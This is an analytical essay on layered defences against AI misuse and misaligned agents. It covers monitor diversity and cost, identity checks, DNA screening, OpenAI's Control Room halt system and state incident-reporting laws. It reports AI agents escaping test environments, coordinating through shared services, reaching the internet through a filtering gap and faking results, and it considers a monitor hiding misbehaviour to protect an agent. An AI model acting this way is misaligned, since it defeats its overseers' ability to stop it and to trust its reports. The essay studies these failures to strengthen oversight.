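The remaining group, governance, includes some tools that work only because people can go to prison. Bidders for public contracts may have to sign a statement that they didn't consult their competitors, which makes it easier to prosecute them if they lied. A signed statement from an AI would be of little use, but one from the executive responsible for it could still help. Separation of duties applies better to AI. The team that trains agents to perform well should not also decide what counts as a collusion alarm. Regulators also rotate staff to keep them from getting too close to an industry. A developer could rotate its monitors, but replacing one copy of a model with another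 would change almost nothing.

### Are monitors from another family worth the money?

Idowu and colleagues recommend mixing AI providers because agents built on the same model are more likely to settle on the same strategy. Mixing providers probably helps more against a planted loyalty than against shared mistakes.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing as the work being monitored. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, the company will not pass this cost on to customers and has not said what share of its total computing it monitors. If a second monitor used as much computing as the first, the total would rise to about 40%. Yang's results suggest that the second monitor would add the equivalent of less than half an independent monitor, whereas a fixed list of forbidden actions would add more and take almost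 no computing to run.

The second monitor could instead run on a random 5% of jobs, which would add only one percentage point to the overhead. The sample has to include jobs that the first monitor cleared, because those include any misbehavior it missed. If agents misbehaved in 100 separate jobs, the sample would have a 99.4% chance of including at least one of them. It would have only a 5% chance of including a single disastrous job. Sampling is therefore a good way to discover a monitor's blind spots, but it would probably not prevent the first serious accident.

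A company that used a rival's closed model as a monitor would also have to send the rival confidential records of unreleased research. It could avoid this by running another developer's open-weight model on its own computers. That model would probably be some months behind the agent it was monitoring and might not be able to interpret everything the agent did.

### Knowing who the customer is

Verified access means giving dangerous abilities only to people whose identity and purpose a company has checked. It has become more important as those abilities have grown. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes Astra as the company's first model that, with the right tools, can find unknown flaws and attack many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

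An identity check usually fails for different reasons than a filter does. Suppose an attacker gets past a chatbot's filters and monitors 5% of the time. Another filter with most of the same weaknesses might reduce that to 4%. An identity check that wrongly accepts one impostor in ten would reduce it to 0.5%, as long as people who are good at disguising a request are no better than others at faking credentials. A criminal working alone may well have only one of these skills, but a state intelligence service probably has both.

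The evidence comes from individual cases and is mixed. Anthropic kept the Russian-speaking group away from its unreleased model, but other people got past its restrictions using stolen keys and the biology platform. Checking a customer once is not enough. Companies also need to limit what each approved account can do and notice changes in how it is used, since a thief will often use an account differently from its owner.

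Strict checks also exclude people who would do useful work. An independent security researcher may have no employer to vouch for them, and a student with a good reason to ask about a disease may have no way to prove it.

### Defences that work whichever AI the attacker uses

Repairing software protects against criminals, open-weight models and misaligned agents. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used exposed credentials and security flaws, and a human intruder could have used them too. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues that defenders now have a brief advantage, a "defender's window", because they can use advanced AI to find and fix flaws before attackers have equally good tools. OpenAI sells the kind of AI it wants defenders to use, but the reasoning is sound as long as the best models stay closed for some months.

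Finding flaws is now much faster than getting people to install the repairs. If a program runs on 10 million computers and half of the remaining users install a repair each week, 625,000 machines are still exposed after four weeks. Those weeks are dangerous because attackers can use AI to turn published repairs into working attacks. OpenAI also points to older problems, such as weak access controls and underfunded maintenance, that a better model won't solve by itself.

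Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who is buying. These checks can stop an attacker even after every safeguard on a chatbot has failed. In a computer-only study, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), Microsoft researchers led by Bruce Wittmann used AI to redesign proteins of concern. Screening software missed many of the new versions, but after updates it caught about 97% of the versions judged most likely to work.

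The study shows that AI can weaken a layer outside the chatbot, but also that defenders can repair that layer once someone has tested it. However, if 49 of 50 DNA suppliers screen every order, an attacker only needs to find the one that doesn't. Screening also can't stop someone who gets a dangerous organism without ordering DNA.

### What OpenAI changed after its agents escaped

By August 2026 OpenAI had paused some training, isolated its research jobs more strictly and extended its monitoring, which had concentrated on the runs it considered riskiest. It also began removing shared services of the kind agents had used as a message board. The new network controls are an attempt to remove a common cause of failure. OpenAI says it designed them so that breaking into one job or service would not by itself give access to the internet.

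The new arrangements soon failed too, but this time in halting a training run rather than in detecting a problem. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that on 20 September an agent in training found a gap in the network filtering and sent questions to an outside chatbot. An alert went off about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful question, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The alert should have stopped the training run automatically, but the run continued for roughly another two and a half hours, until staff shut it down themselves.

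OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models, then resumed training on 1 October without internet access. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the central system the company built to stop research jobs. 凤凰网's Chinese news report *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains that the system checks whether a job still has permission to run each time the job requests more output from a model. A stopped job can continue for up to 35 seconds because the computers briefly store earlier permissions. If Control Room breaks down or somebody tampers with it, the models refuse every request until it is working again.

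This last feature helps guard against shared failures. A power cut that disabled an ordinary off switch could leave an agent running with nobody able to stop it, whereas a fault in Control Room stops the agent too. But the same fault also stops legitimate research.

Control Room still needs a signal to stop a job. If an alert took 12 minutes, as in September, and staff then used the full 30 minutes that the August rules allow them, the halt would account for only 35 seconds of about 43 minutes. OpenAI now stops a job automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Automatic stopping removes the wait for staff but not the time needed to detect the problem. If a monitor misses the problem or hides it to protect the agent, Control Room may never receive an order to halt.

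Cutting off the internet is a better complement to monitoring because it doesn't require anyone to recognise bad behaviour, but it isn't perfect either. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that METR and Redwood Research announced in October that they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. This suggests that the containment has weaknesses and that outside testing can find them. OpenAI had also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

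OpenAI uses the halt system for all its frontier research and is extending it to other research. It says it has separate ways to withdraw the models it offers to the public. Neither would stop a stolen copy or an open-weight model. Stan also reports experts' doubts about "kill switches" in general, because large models run in data centres around the world and a company may not control all of them.

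### Who checks the companies?

After the Hugging Face attack, METR asked AI companies to log serious incidents and let independent researchers lead or review the investigations. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers broke out of test environments, faked results or otherwise acted against their users' intentions.

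METR wants investigators to find out whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the company's planned remedy would deal with the cause. To do that, they would need to run the models themselves, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data. They might also retrain a model without some of its data to see whether the behaviour disappears. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, compared with the six days allowed for the July investigation.

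An investigation can reveal a cause of failure that several layers share, although it doesn't block an attack. Enough investigations would also give AI developers the kind of failure record that nuclear engineers rely on. A list of 44 incidents is a start, but too short to show how often two particular safeguards fail together.

Some reporting is already compulsory. Since January 2026, California's Senate Bill 53 has required large developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will require developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to report them within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster describes Illinois's law as the first in any US state to require annual independent audits of large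 frontier developers (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

The federal government has relied on promises instead. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed in September. In December they agreed to the dates in the table, which come from *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

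| Measure | Main duties | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's Senate Bill 53 | Publish a safety framework; report incidents within 15 days | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois' Senate Bill 315 | Annual independent audits | Takes effect at the start of 2027; audits begin in 2028 |
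| White House accord, first deadline | Form a safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for technical controls | Promised by 31 December 2026 |
| White House accord, second deadline | Put minimum internal standards in place; aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance | Promised by 31 January 2027 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Keep the ability to shut down, slow or suspend models | Proposed in Congress |
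| METR's proposal | Independent investigations of serious incidents | No general duty to allow them |

The White House accord sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so a company could keep its promise by hiring an auditor who hasn't yet examined anything. A rival federal bill would leave control of any shutdown switch with the companies, but Senator Rand Paul blocked it in September. California Governor Gavin Newsom has ordered state officials to work towards developing a kill switch for frontier models.

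A strict reporting deadline doesn't help until a company knows that something has happened. According to The Decoder, at least a week passed in July between the first problematic behaviour and OpenAI's realisation that its own models were responsible. The scope of the rules also matters, because the agents were in an internal test, not a public product. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the California and EU laws, applies to the company's released models, but to internal ones only in some cases.

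Auditors add the most protection when they gather their own evidence. An auditor who reads the company's summary of its AI monitor's alarms depends on the same monitor as everyone else. If all six companies hired the same auditing firm, their audits would all have the same blind spots.

### Few guarded systems or many different ones?

Concentrating advanced AI in a few well-guarded systems makes misuse harder, because each can have filters, identity checks and people watching for attacks. It also makes the world's agents and monitors more alike. Wide release makes them more varied but makes misuse easier.

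If every agent in the world ran on one model, a hidden fault in that model could affect all of them at once, whereas with ten equally popular models it could affect only a tenth. But having more developers would give attackers more chances to find a serious gap in safeguards against misuse. If each developer had an independent 10% chance of leaving such a gap, the chance that attackers could find one somewhere would rise from 10% with one developer to 65% with ten. Open-weight release would increase the risk of misuse further.

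Developers can avoid part of this dilemma by restricting only the newest dangerous abilities while sharing weaker models that others can study and use as monitors. This would give defenders a wider variety of models without giving attackers the most powerful tools. It works only while weaker models can still interpret what the strongest ones are doing, and each restriction helps only until open models gain the same abilities.

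Privacy limits what companies can do against both failures. To recognise a plan that someone has divided into harmless-looking parts, a company has to keep and connect people's requests. If the parts went to several companies, those companies would have to share their records. Most of the records would concern innocent people, and a government looking for dissidents would also find the records useful, as the surveillance systems in Mali and Iran suggest. Outside investigators may also need transcripts that contain customers' private information.

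Safeguards also slow companies down. OpenAI says securing its research environment involved "great cost and delays to frontier research", and in August it was still holding back its largest planned training run. Rivals can overtake a company that accepts such delays voluntarily. Laws that apply to every large developer reduce that disadvantage, but state laws can't bind developers that operate entirely abroad, including some of the developers that release the strongest open-weight models.
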